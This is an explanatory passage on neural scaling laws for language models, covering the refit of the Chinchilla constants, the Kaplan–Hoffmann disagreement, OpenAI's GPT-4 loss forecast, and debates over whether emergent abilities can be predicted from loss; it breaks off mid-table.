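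If the developer now has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between model size and training text, each grows by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The size term falls to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, which gives a loss of about 1.86. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss to about 1.81.

The developer must then decide whether a reduction of less than 0.1 is worth ten times the money. At a loss of 1.94, a model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14%, and at 1.86, about 15.5%. Even a perfect model would reach only about 18%. Nobody can tell from these figures what the larger model would be useful for. Companies have invested anyway, partly because earlier reductions of this kind came with large improvements in what models could do, and partly because, as Ganguli and colleagues noted, a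 reliable forecast makes scaling look more like ordinary engineering than a gamble. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores on single tasks can level off or fall while the loss improves smoothly.

The formula is more directly useful for comparing designs. If two versions of a network reach the same loss and one needs half the compute, the developer can choose the more efficient one without knowing how capable a model with that loss would be. The comparison has to use the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, because both affect the loss. It also covers only pretraining, and reinforcement learning needs separate scaling laws.

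### Checking the constants

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, checked them in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour.

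Besiroglu and colleagues doubted the precision of the original estimates. Using the formula, Hoffmann's team had reported that *a* lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated it would require about 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers later confirmed the cause. The team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding also added error. The paper gave β as 0.28, but the team's files had 0.2849, and a small change in an exponent matters when it is applied to a number as large as a trillion.

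The refitted constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table compares what the two sets of constants imply for Chinchilla, for its larger successors in the worked example, and for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. The losses are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
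|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two versions give nearly the same prediction for Gopher, but their predictions diverge as compute grows. Under the refit, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.05, compared with 0.07 under the published constants. A developer who relied on the published version would have overestimated the benefit by more than a third.

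Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, but their published constants imply that the best ratio at that scale is about 70. The refit also resolves this contradiction, because its constants imply about 20, in line with the two methods that didn't use the formula. The team's practical advice was therefore sound, although the constants in their best-known equation were inaccurate.

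A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a developer also has to pay to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers deliberately train small models on far more text than this ratio calls for because small models are cheaper to run. With the refitted constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla, trained on twice as much text, would have a loss only about 0.005 higher and would need about half as much computation to produce each token.

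Models such as DeepSeek-V4 use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so it isn't clear which parameters to count when calculating the ratio of training tokens to parameters. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on about 20 tokens per parameter if all parameters are counted, or about 670 if only those used for each token are counted.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company trained a series of smaller models with the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted their losses with a simpler formula that depends only on compute, *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *c* is the unavoidable loss and *b* is negative. It then forecast GPT-4's loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

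OpenAI made this forecast shortly after the training run started, without using any results from the run. The forecast therefore can't have been the basis for the decision to begin training. The company used it to check that the run was going as it should. A final loss well above the curve would have suggested a fault in the software or the data, or that the curve no longer predicted the loss accurately.

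OpenAI also tried to forecast a result that people care about more, GPT-4's performance on HumanEval. In this test, a model writes short functions in the programming language Python, and a program checks whether they work. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. It forecast the average, across problems, of the logarithm of the share of attempts that succeed, rather than the usual score, which is the percentage of problems solved. This average rises noticeably when a model improves from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred, which would hardly affect the usual score.

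OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four of the other five. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

OpenAI could estimate a success rate only for problems that the smaller models solved at least occasionally, so it left out the hardest ones. Its forecasts therefore covered how much better GPT-4 would become at those problems. They gave no information about problems that the smaller models never solved, which is where a new ability would appear.

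One trend even reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 did much better at this than all of OpenAI's earlier models, which had become worse as they grew, so extending their trend would have wrongly predicted a poor result.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how impressive the successes were. OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish, and it disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so nobody else could repeat the calculation. Still, its prediction of the loss was about right, even though it extrapolated over a factor of 10,000 in compute. The company said it hoped to register forecasts for a range of abilities before future training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

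### A larger model or more text

A scaling law published two years before Chinchilla led developers to use their compute badly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they reported that loss falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute, *C*, and estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to *C*^0.73. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times as large but use less than twice as much text. Hoffmann's exponent of about 0.5 implies increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

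The difference in recommended model size grows with the compute budget. If compute increases a thousandfold, the optimal model is 155 times as large by Kaplan's exponent and 32 times as large by Hoffmann's.

Developers made their models larger but hardly increased the amount of training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same amount of text for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia used slightly less for a model with 530 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model trained with the same computing power as Gopher would have had only 40 to 70 billion parameters.

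The team tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. The comparison is imperfect because the team had also switched to a better optimiser and had only these two runs at large scale. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size and correspondingly cheaper to run.

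The formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute the bad advice wasted. With the published constants, a model with a better balance of size and text could have matched Gopher's loss using less than a third of its compute. With the refitted constants, it would have needed about half. Either way, a large part of Gopher's compute went to parameters that it had too little training text to use well.

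Hoffmann's team suspected that the disagreement came from the *learning rate*, which determines how much the training program adjusts the parameters at each step. Programs normally reduce it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's team hadn't matched this reduction to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation and several others in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They recreated Kaplan's set-up, then corrected the suspected flaws one after another, estimating the exponent each time. The table shows their results on one of two collections of web text, and the other gave similar figures.

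| Set-up | Exponent *a* for model size |
|---|---:|
| As in Kaplan's study | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 |

(The exponent in the top row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team had first obtained 0.88 and then adjusted it for the batch size, the amount of text the program processes between adjustments.)

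The learning-rate explanation accounted for little of the gap. Leaving out the network's final layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token, mattered much more. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, this omission underestimates the computation by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. Another large factor was *warmup*, the period at the start of training when the program gradually raises the learning rate. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models on small budgets would ideally have finished training by about then, so they needed extra text just to get through it. The batch size was also too large for these models, so a small budget allowed only a few hundred adjustments in all.

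Each of these flaws affected small models more than large ones. An error that shrinks with model size changes the slope of the line instead of just shifting it up or down, and a wrong slope matters more the further one extrapolates. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) independently reached a similar diagnosis. They attribute much of the gap to Kaplan's team not counting some parameters, which make up a large share of the total in the small models the team used.

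Kaplan's losses lay close to a simple curve over many orders of magnitude, but the curve was still a poor guide to allocating a compute budget.

### How small the small runs can be

Scaling laws are appealing because small experiments are cheap. But developers now spend more on experiments than on the final training run, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers had concluded that laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are unreliable, so they experimented with larger ones. Lourie's team, at Meta and New York University, argues that the unreliability came mostly from tuning the small models badly.

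Researchers fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with 67 million to 134 million, and tested it on a held-out size of 268 million. At each size they tried many *configurations*, combinations of settings such as the learning rate and batch size. When they used the best of 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16 they still couldn't estimate it reliably, and with 64 it was visible but extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate law.

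A scaling law describes the lowest loss that models of each size can reach, so a badly tuned run lies above the curve by an unknown amount. Small models are more likely to be badly tuned because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the configurations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A model with 4 million parameters takes less than an hour to train on a single chip, so a developer can try hundreds of configurations.

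Lourie and colleagues also compared six ways of counting parameters and found that all of them gave reasonable laws. This seems to contradict the work on Kaplan's mistake, where counting mattered a great deal. The results probably differ because Lourie's team judged a law by how well it forecasts the loss, while Porian's and Pearce's teams looked at how it divides the budget between model size and training text. The pattern is reversed for lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, which had little effect on the recommended division in Porian's experiments but cut the squared error of the loss forecasts by 98% in Lourie's. A law can therefore forecast the loss well and still divide the budget badly, or the reverse, so a developer needs to check both.

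Even with good tuning, Lourie's team warn against extrapolating far. They fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart farther from it. At large enough scales, the size and data terms almost vanish and the forecast depends mainly on *E*, the unavoidable loss. Small models' losses are far above *E*, so small errors in those losses become large errors in the estimate of *E*.

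The warning mattered when Lourie's team compared two network designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they place a step that keeps the network's internal signals at a stable size. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie's team reached the same conclusion using about as much compute as a handful of runs at a billion parameters. Pre-norm was easier to tune and improved faster over the sizes they tested. When they extended the curves, post-norm eventually came out ahead if they gave each design its own value of *E*, but not if they assumed the same *E* for both. They trusted the results near the data and chose pre-norm.

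Their test also extrapolates only a modest distance. A model with 268 million parameters is about eight times as large as the largest they used for fitting, and it takes about 60 times as much compute to train if the training text grows in proportion. OpenAI's forecast succeeded over a much longer range, which suggests that careful developers can extrapolate further, but it is a single case.

### Many curves through the same points

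Large companies still base decisions on these forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, say that scaling laws influence network design and the division of compute in the most advanced models, and that forecasts from these laws can settle extremely expensive training decisions. Frei works at Google DeepMind, where Mlodozeniec was a student researcher when he did the work. They found that the usual way of fitting the law hides much of the uncertainty.

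A fitting program returns one curve, although others may match the data equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu's team had reconstructed and one from Meta's Llama 3 models. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to each set in roughly the standard way. Then they searched for other curves that matched the runs at least as well, and extended them to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 for the set with the smallest gap and 146 for the set with the largest.

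Some of this disagreement arises because the standard search doesn't find the best-fitting curve. But a better search wouldn't remove all of it. In artificial data that Mlodozeniec and Frei constructed, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of about 75.

The factors are so large partly because the loss changes so slowly with compute. In the worked example, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.05 to 0.07, so two curves whose predicted losses differ by that amount differ about tenfold in the compute they imply for a given loss. A developer can predict the loss from a fixed compute budget fairly accurately, but may be wrong by a factor of ten or more about the budget needed to reach a particular loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei report extremes, not typical errors, and don't estimate how likely each curve is to be right. They recommend that developers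 look at the whole range of forecasts from well-fitting curves before spending the money, and they provide a method for calculating that range.

Smaller steps would help, because a developer that adds each new model to the data used to fit the curve might have to extrapolate by only a factor of ten instead of several hundred. But the latest model fits on the same curve only if the developer keeps the method and the training data much the same. DeepSeek redesigned so much between V3 and V4 that V3's loss would have been a poor guide to V4's curve.

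## Why does a predictable loss not give a predictable ability?

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that scaling laws turn model building from trial and error into more of a "predictable engineering process", but also that specific abilities can appear abruptly, at a scale nobody foresaw. Both can be true because developers can predict the loss, which any one ability affects only a little.

### A task is a tiny part of the average

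Suppose that sums make up one millionth of the text, and that a larger model's loss on them is 3 units lower than a smaller model's. This difference multiplies the probability of the right token by *e*³, or about 20, so if the smaller model gave the right answer a probability of 4%, the larger one would give it 80%. But the average loss falls by only 3 × 0.000001, or 0.000003. In the worked example for Chinchilla, ten times the compute lowered the average by 0.05 to 0.07, roughly 20,000 times as much, so nobody could tell from the loss curve that the model had learned to add.

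A forecaster who knows that the average loss will fall by 0.06 still can't work out where the model will improve. The scaling law is compatible with the loss falling by 0.06 on all of the text, or by 3 on 2% of it and not at all on the rest.

The average stays smooth because irregularities in single tasks mostly cancel out, as single days do in Ganguli's comparison with the weather. If a million unrelated tasks each improved at a random point, the random part of their average would be a thousandth as large as that of a single task. Real tasks are related, since a model that gets better at arithmetic probably gets better at physics too. Their irregularities therefore cancel less completely, but evidently still enough to keep the loss smooth.

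This argument shows that sudden gains are compatible with a smooth loss, but it doesn't show that they will happen. Ganguli and colleagues say it isn't clear when or why they do. Besides GPT-3's addition, they cite Gopher's results on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full model scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters doubled to 138 billion, after hardly rising over the previous hundredfold increase. Researchers dispute how much of such jumps comes from the way the tests are scored. Ganguli and colleagues also found that larger models usually improve on most tasks, so a lower loss is generally a good sign, but developers can't use it to predict which tasks will improve or by how much.

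### Which text to measure the loss on

To predict test scores from loss, a forecaster first has to choose which text to measure the loss on. Models trained on different data have training losses on different text, so researchers compare them on a common sample, the *validation text*. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that the choice of validation text can reverse the conclusion.

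Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed models that another team had trained, some on C4, a collection of web pages, and some on RedPajama, a more varied collection. One test was CoQA, in which a model answers questions in a conversation about a passage. When the researchers measured the loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to have better CoQA scores for a given loss. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do better, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same both times.

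This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of program code and C4 contains very little. A model trained on C4 has to be quite strong in general before it reaches a low loss on code, so it will tend to beat a RedPajama model with the same loss on code. Neither measurement is wrong, but a developer using this method to choose training data could pick either collection, depending on which text they measure loss on, and nobody has a clear rule for choosing that text.

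### The probability of the wrong answers

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, for example, a model reads about an everyday scene and picks the most likely of four continuations. In one scene, a woman is trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away. The right answer is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, and one wrong answer is that she gets into the bath with it. A program usually calculates the probability the model assigns to each continuation and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.

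Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to score to see where predictability disappears. It starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, which is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself, *p*(right). The program then divides by the total probability of all the answers on offer:

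share of the right answer = *p*(right) / [*p*(right) + *p*(wrong₁) + *p*(wrong₂) + *p*(wrong₃)].

Finally, the model gets one point if the right answer has the largest share and none otherwise. Accuracy is the average number of points per question.

Schaeffer's team studied five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score at each stage across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the logarithm of *p*(right), but for only about 40% after the division. Converting the shares to points weakened the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed much the same pattern.

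The loss on the right answer doesn't reliably predict the score, because the score also depends on how the model spreads probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it divides the other 0.6 equally among three wrong answers, giving each 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one of them. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

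A model can even start getting a question wrong as its loss on the right answer falls. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong answers as well as the right one, perhaps because the wrong answers are also plausible English. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.010 and the most likely wrong answer 0.008, while a larger model gives them 0.020 and 0.030. The larger model's loss on the right answer is 0.69 lower, but it gets the question wrong.

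Schaeffer and colleagues think these accidents don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. They also tried the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves instead of awarding whole points. This hardly helped, because the Brier score depends on the wrong answers too. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer to every question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate so many trends accurately.

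This explains very well why it is hard to predict whether a model will get a particular question right, but it explains less convincingly why whole benchmarks are hard to predict. For a benchmark, a forecaster needs to know only how many questions the model will get right. That number may be fairly predictable even though the individual answers aren't, if the relation between right and wrong answers changes slowly with scale.

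### Scores near chance

Small models often score no better on a test than random guessing. Their scores then contain almost no information about how larger models will do, even if the small models are improving.

Part of the problem is sampling error. On a test with 500 questions and four choices, guessing gives 25% on average, with a standard error of about 2 points. A developer who sees scores of 24%, 26% and 27% from successively larger models can't tell whether the models are improving, even though their loss on the right answers may be falling steadily. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) observed a model whose loss on the right answers followed a smooth curve even though it never rose above chance on ARC-Challenge.

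The format of the question also affects how predictable a test score is. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, note that models can't reliably answer by naming a letter until they have several billion parameters. When the test instead compares the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer, much smaller models show steady progress on the same questions. A forecaster can therefore make scores more predictable by changing the format, but people who use a chatbot ask it for an answer and don't compare probabilities.

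### How many tasks improve smoothly

To find out how common irregular behaviour is, Lourie, Hu and Cho went through 46 tasks from the earlier study whose models they had reanalysed. They counted a task as predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 did, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- *inverse*, where larger models do worse;
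- *nonmonotonic*, where scores rise and then fall, or the reverse;
- *noisy*, where there is a trend but the scores are widely scattered around it;
- *trendless*, where scale makes no visible difference;
- *breakthrough*, where scores stay flat and then climb steeply.

The same task can fall into different groups in different studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, were nonmonotonic in this study but improved smoothly in another, which used different prompts, a different network and a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second study because its models were too similar in loss to show the trend. Mistakes can also produce irregular results. The first study's testing software had an incorrect answer key for one benchmark, and Lourie, Hu and Cho left that benchmark out of their analysis.

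So the 39% shouldn't be read as the share of abilities that are predictable in principle. Lourie, Hu and Cho used data from existing studies, mostly of small models, and the models in the second study had at most a billion parameters. They present their result as a finding about current practice, which better methods might improve. Their standard was also fairly strict. A breakthrough task may follow an S-shaped curve quite closely, and a forecaster who expects that shape can fit it if some of the small models' scores have already started to rise.

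Their conclusion that nobody should assume a task is predictable without checking is better supported. For most of these tasks, a developer who extended a straight line would have been using the wrong kind of curve.

### Forecasting a score in two stages

Bhagia and colleagues did expect an S-shaped curve. They wanted to forecast the scores of two models from OLMo 2, an openly documented family: a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. They trained 16 small models on the same mixture of data, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute the two large models needed.

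Rather than go straight from the general loss to the score, they used the *task loss*, the model's loss on the right answers to that particular test. This gets round the small-slice problem, because sums, say, now make up the whole average instead of a millionth of it. In the first stage, they fitted Hoffmann's formula to the task loss, with separate constants for each test. In the second, they converted the task loss *L* into accuracy with a curve that can be written as

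accuracy = *b* + *a* / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀))).

When the loss is high, the fraction is close to zero and accuracy stays at *b*, roughly the level of guessing. When the loss is low, accuracy approaches *a* + *b*. The curve is steepest at *L*₀, and *k* sets how steep it is. If all the small models are still on the flat part near *b*, their scores can be used to estimate *b* but provide almost no information about *L*₀ or *k*. This is another form of the problem with scores near chance.

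On four of the eight tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Over all eight, the average error was about 4 points. The forecasts were poor on ARC-Challenge, where errors of 7% in the task loss and about 8% in the conversion to accuracy combined to put the smaller model's predicted accuracy off by 17%. The errors can also offset each other. On BoolQ, which Bhagia's team had left out of the main eight because it was noisy, an 11% error in the loss led to only a 2% error in the accuracy, so a good forecast may be partly luck.

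They also found a warning sign that a developer can check in advance: how much a small model's task loss varies across the last ten saved versions from its training run. Tests with more variation tended to have larger errors in the second stage, with a correlation of 0.82. Tests with many questions, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, were among the steadiest. This suggests that part of the unpredictability comes from the tests, and that longer and better tests would reduce it.

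### Forecasting a score directly

Researchers at Apple got good results without going through the loss at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed. They found that a simple power law describes accuracy, *Q*, on twelve popular tests:

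−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α,

where *C* is training compute and *A* and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A score of 40% on a four-choice test becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.20.

The table gives an invented example of such a law, with α set to 0.2 and accuracy set to 50% at 10,000 times the smallest model's compute.

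| Training compute, relative to the smallest model | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 76% |

Accuracy rises slowly, then faster, then slowly again, although the formula has no threshold. Someone who tested only the smallest model might have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to their smaller runs and used it to forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. The average error was about 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to nearly 6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also tried two-stage forecasts on their own models and got errors about three times as large as with the direct law, which they think is because mistakes in the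 first stage get larger in the second.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they tried to predict accuracy in a single step, the average error was more than 30 points. The two teams used different formulas, but how far they extrapolated probably matters too. By the usual rule of thumb, Bhagia's target models needed about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs, a much longer extrapolation than Krajewski's team attempted. The Krajewski result shows that scores can be predictable over a modest increase in compute, but it doesn't show that the same formula would work over a 200-fold increase.

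Krajewski and colleagues studied only pretraining, and kept the data mixture and training method the same throughout. They ignored runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy, so in the invented example they would have had to start from the second row. Each task also had its own minimum amount of compute, below which the forecasts were unreliable. The law describes how an ability grows once it has begun to show. Forecasting the point at which it will begin to show is harder and needs other methods.

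### What the best models reach

People mostly use models after post-training, which can change scores a great deal. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked what score a developer could hope to reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected about 5,000 existing test results and added more than 2,000 of their own. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the attainable score by fitting an S-shaped curve with 98% of the models below it.

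This upper limit nearly always rose with compute, whereas before post-training a model with more compute quite often scored lower than one with less. On four of the benchmarks, the limit also held for later models. Zhang's team fitted it to one period's models so that 98% should score below it, and the share of the next period's models that did so was within 2 percentage points of that figure. But on difficult mathematics problems, later models kept exceeding the limit as developers found better ways to train for such problems.

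An investor could use such a curve to judge whether a target is realistic. With 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, the estimated limit on the mathematics problems was 54%, though a particular model may score far below that. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the curve stayed valid over time, but only for amounts of compute that both periods covered, so they did not test whether it extends to models trained with more compute.

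### Equal loss, equal ability

Loss seems to be a good guide to ability in one case, when models have learned from the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models and concluded that two models with the same training data and the same loss will perform about equally well on other tasks, even if their designs are very different. The designs included Llama, a Transformer, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently.

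For models trained on the same data, the loss on a test, *L*(test), followed the loss on ordinary text, *L*(text), along a curve of the form

*L*(test) = *K* × (*L*(text) − *E*₁)^κ + *E*₂,

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest losses that training on this data could achieve on the text and on the test, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. Changing the size of the model or the settings of the optimiser moved a model along the curve. Changing the training data put it on a different curve.

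The table gives some of their results for models with about 420 million parameters. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages. The Pile is a mixture of many kinds of text, used here without its copyrighted parts. ARC-Easy contains simpler questions than ARC-Challenge.

| Training data | Design | Loss on text of the same kind | Loss on right answers, ARC-Easy | Loss on right answers, MMLU |
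|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

On MMLU, the training data made far more difference than the model's design. But models with different designs don't match perfectly, even when trained on the same data. On ARC-Easy, the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu differ by 0.46, more than the difference between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and The Pile. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention possible exceptions, such as a method that adds layers to the network during training.

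These figures are losses on the right answers, not accuracies, and Schaeffer's work shows that the two can diverge. There is some evidence that accuracy matches as well. In their 2026 work on small experiments, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss on several easy tests for the pre-norm and post-norm designs, and both designs followed the same trend. They conclude that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance".

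Suppose that, for a given collection of training data, a model's score on some task depends only on its loss. Then anyone who has tested one model with a loss of 1.94 knows roughly how every other model with that data and that loss will do. But if the next model is going to reach 1.86, and no model trained on this data has got below 1.94, there is no earlier result at that loss to predict its score from. The score might be slightly higher than at 1.94 or very much higher. Either way, a second model that reached 1.86 would score about the same as the first, so equal loss would still mean equal ability.

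The finding still supports choosing between designs by their loss. A design that reaches every loss with half the compute should also reach every ability with about half the compute, including abilities nobody has thought to test.

Predicting ability from compute stops working when the developer changes the training data, which is often part of the next step. For example, when Krajewski's team trained a set of models on C4 alone, scores on general knowledge tests still rose smoothly with compute, but the models did no better than chance on programming and mathematics.

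## Are sudden new abilities real, or produced by the way they are measured?

The standard example in this dispute is GPT-3's three-digit addition. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tested eight sizes of the model, showing each one some worked sums before it had to answer. Scores were under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The steepest rise was between the last two sizes, and OpenAI trained no version in between. Nobody disputes the scores, but people disagree about whether the ability appeared suddenly somewhere in that range.

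### The 2022 survey

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases like this. They counted an ability as emergent if models did no better than guessing up to some scale and clearly better beyond it. They compared the change to a phase transition, an abrupt physical change such as water freezing. The table gives some of their cases (LaMDA and PaLM are Google models).

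| Ability | Family | Smallest version that had it | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite a popular falsehood | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
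| Doing better on word problems by reasoning in steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Some scores rose steeply. On the questions where a popular falsehood is a tempting answer, the smaller Gopher models did no better than guessing, but the largest scored more than 20% above chance.

The word-meaning test shows that people could misjudge what a model was missing. The full GPT-3 scored at chance when given a single example. OpenAI's researchers suspected the network's design or its training to predict the next word, and suggested training an equally large model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same kind of design and next-word training, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

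The scales in the table can depend on the model and the prompt as well as the ability. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA were close to guessing, a PaLM with only 62 billion parameters did better. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from better training data, with more program code and more languages, and from splitting numbers into single digits. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) compares several model families on three-digit addition without worked examples. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, got 8.8% right, while a 13-billion-parameter model from another family got 0.1%. The full GPT-3 got 34%, less than half its score with examples.

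So the claim that "the ability emerges at 13 billion parameters" applies only to one family of models, trained on particular text and prompted in a particular way. In the last row of the table, for example, a model more than 4,000 times smaller than GPT-3 could learn to add much longer numbers once researchers had trained it to write out the intermediate steps.

### An all-or-nothing score

Wei and colleagues pointed out that if a test gives credit only for an answer that is right in every symbol, a model may improve for a long time before its score moves. In six of the emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers had been falling in small models whose scores were still flat. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already found similar smooth improvement in arithmetic in the GPT-3 family. But Wei and colleagues thought the lack of partial credit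 was at best an incomplete explanation for the sudden gains, because many of their cases were classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford made the catch into a general explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a model that gets each symbol of an answer right with probability *p*. If the symbols are independent and the answer has *L* of them, then

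probability of a fully correct answer = *p*^*L*.

For a ten-symbol answer, this gives:

| Symbols right | Answers fully right |
|---:|---:|
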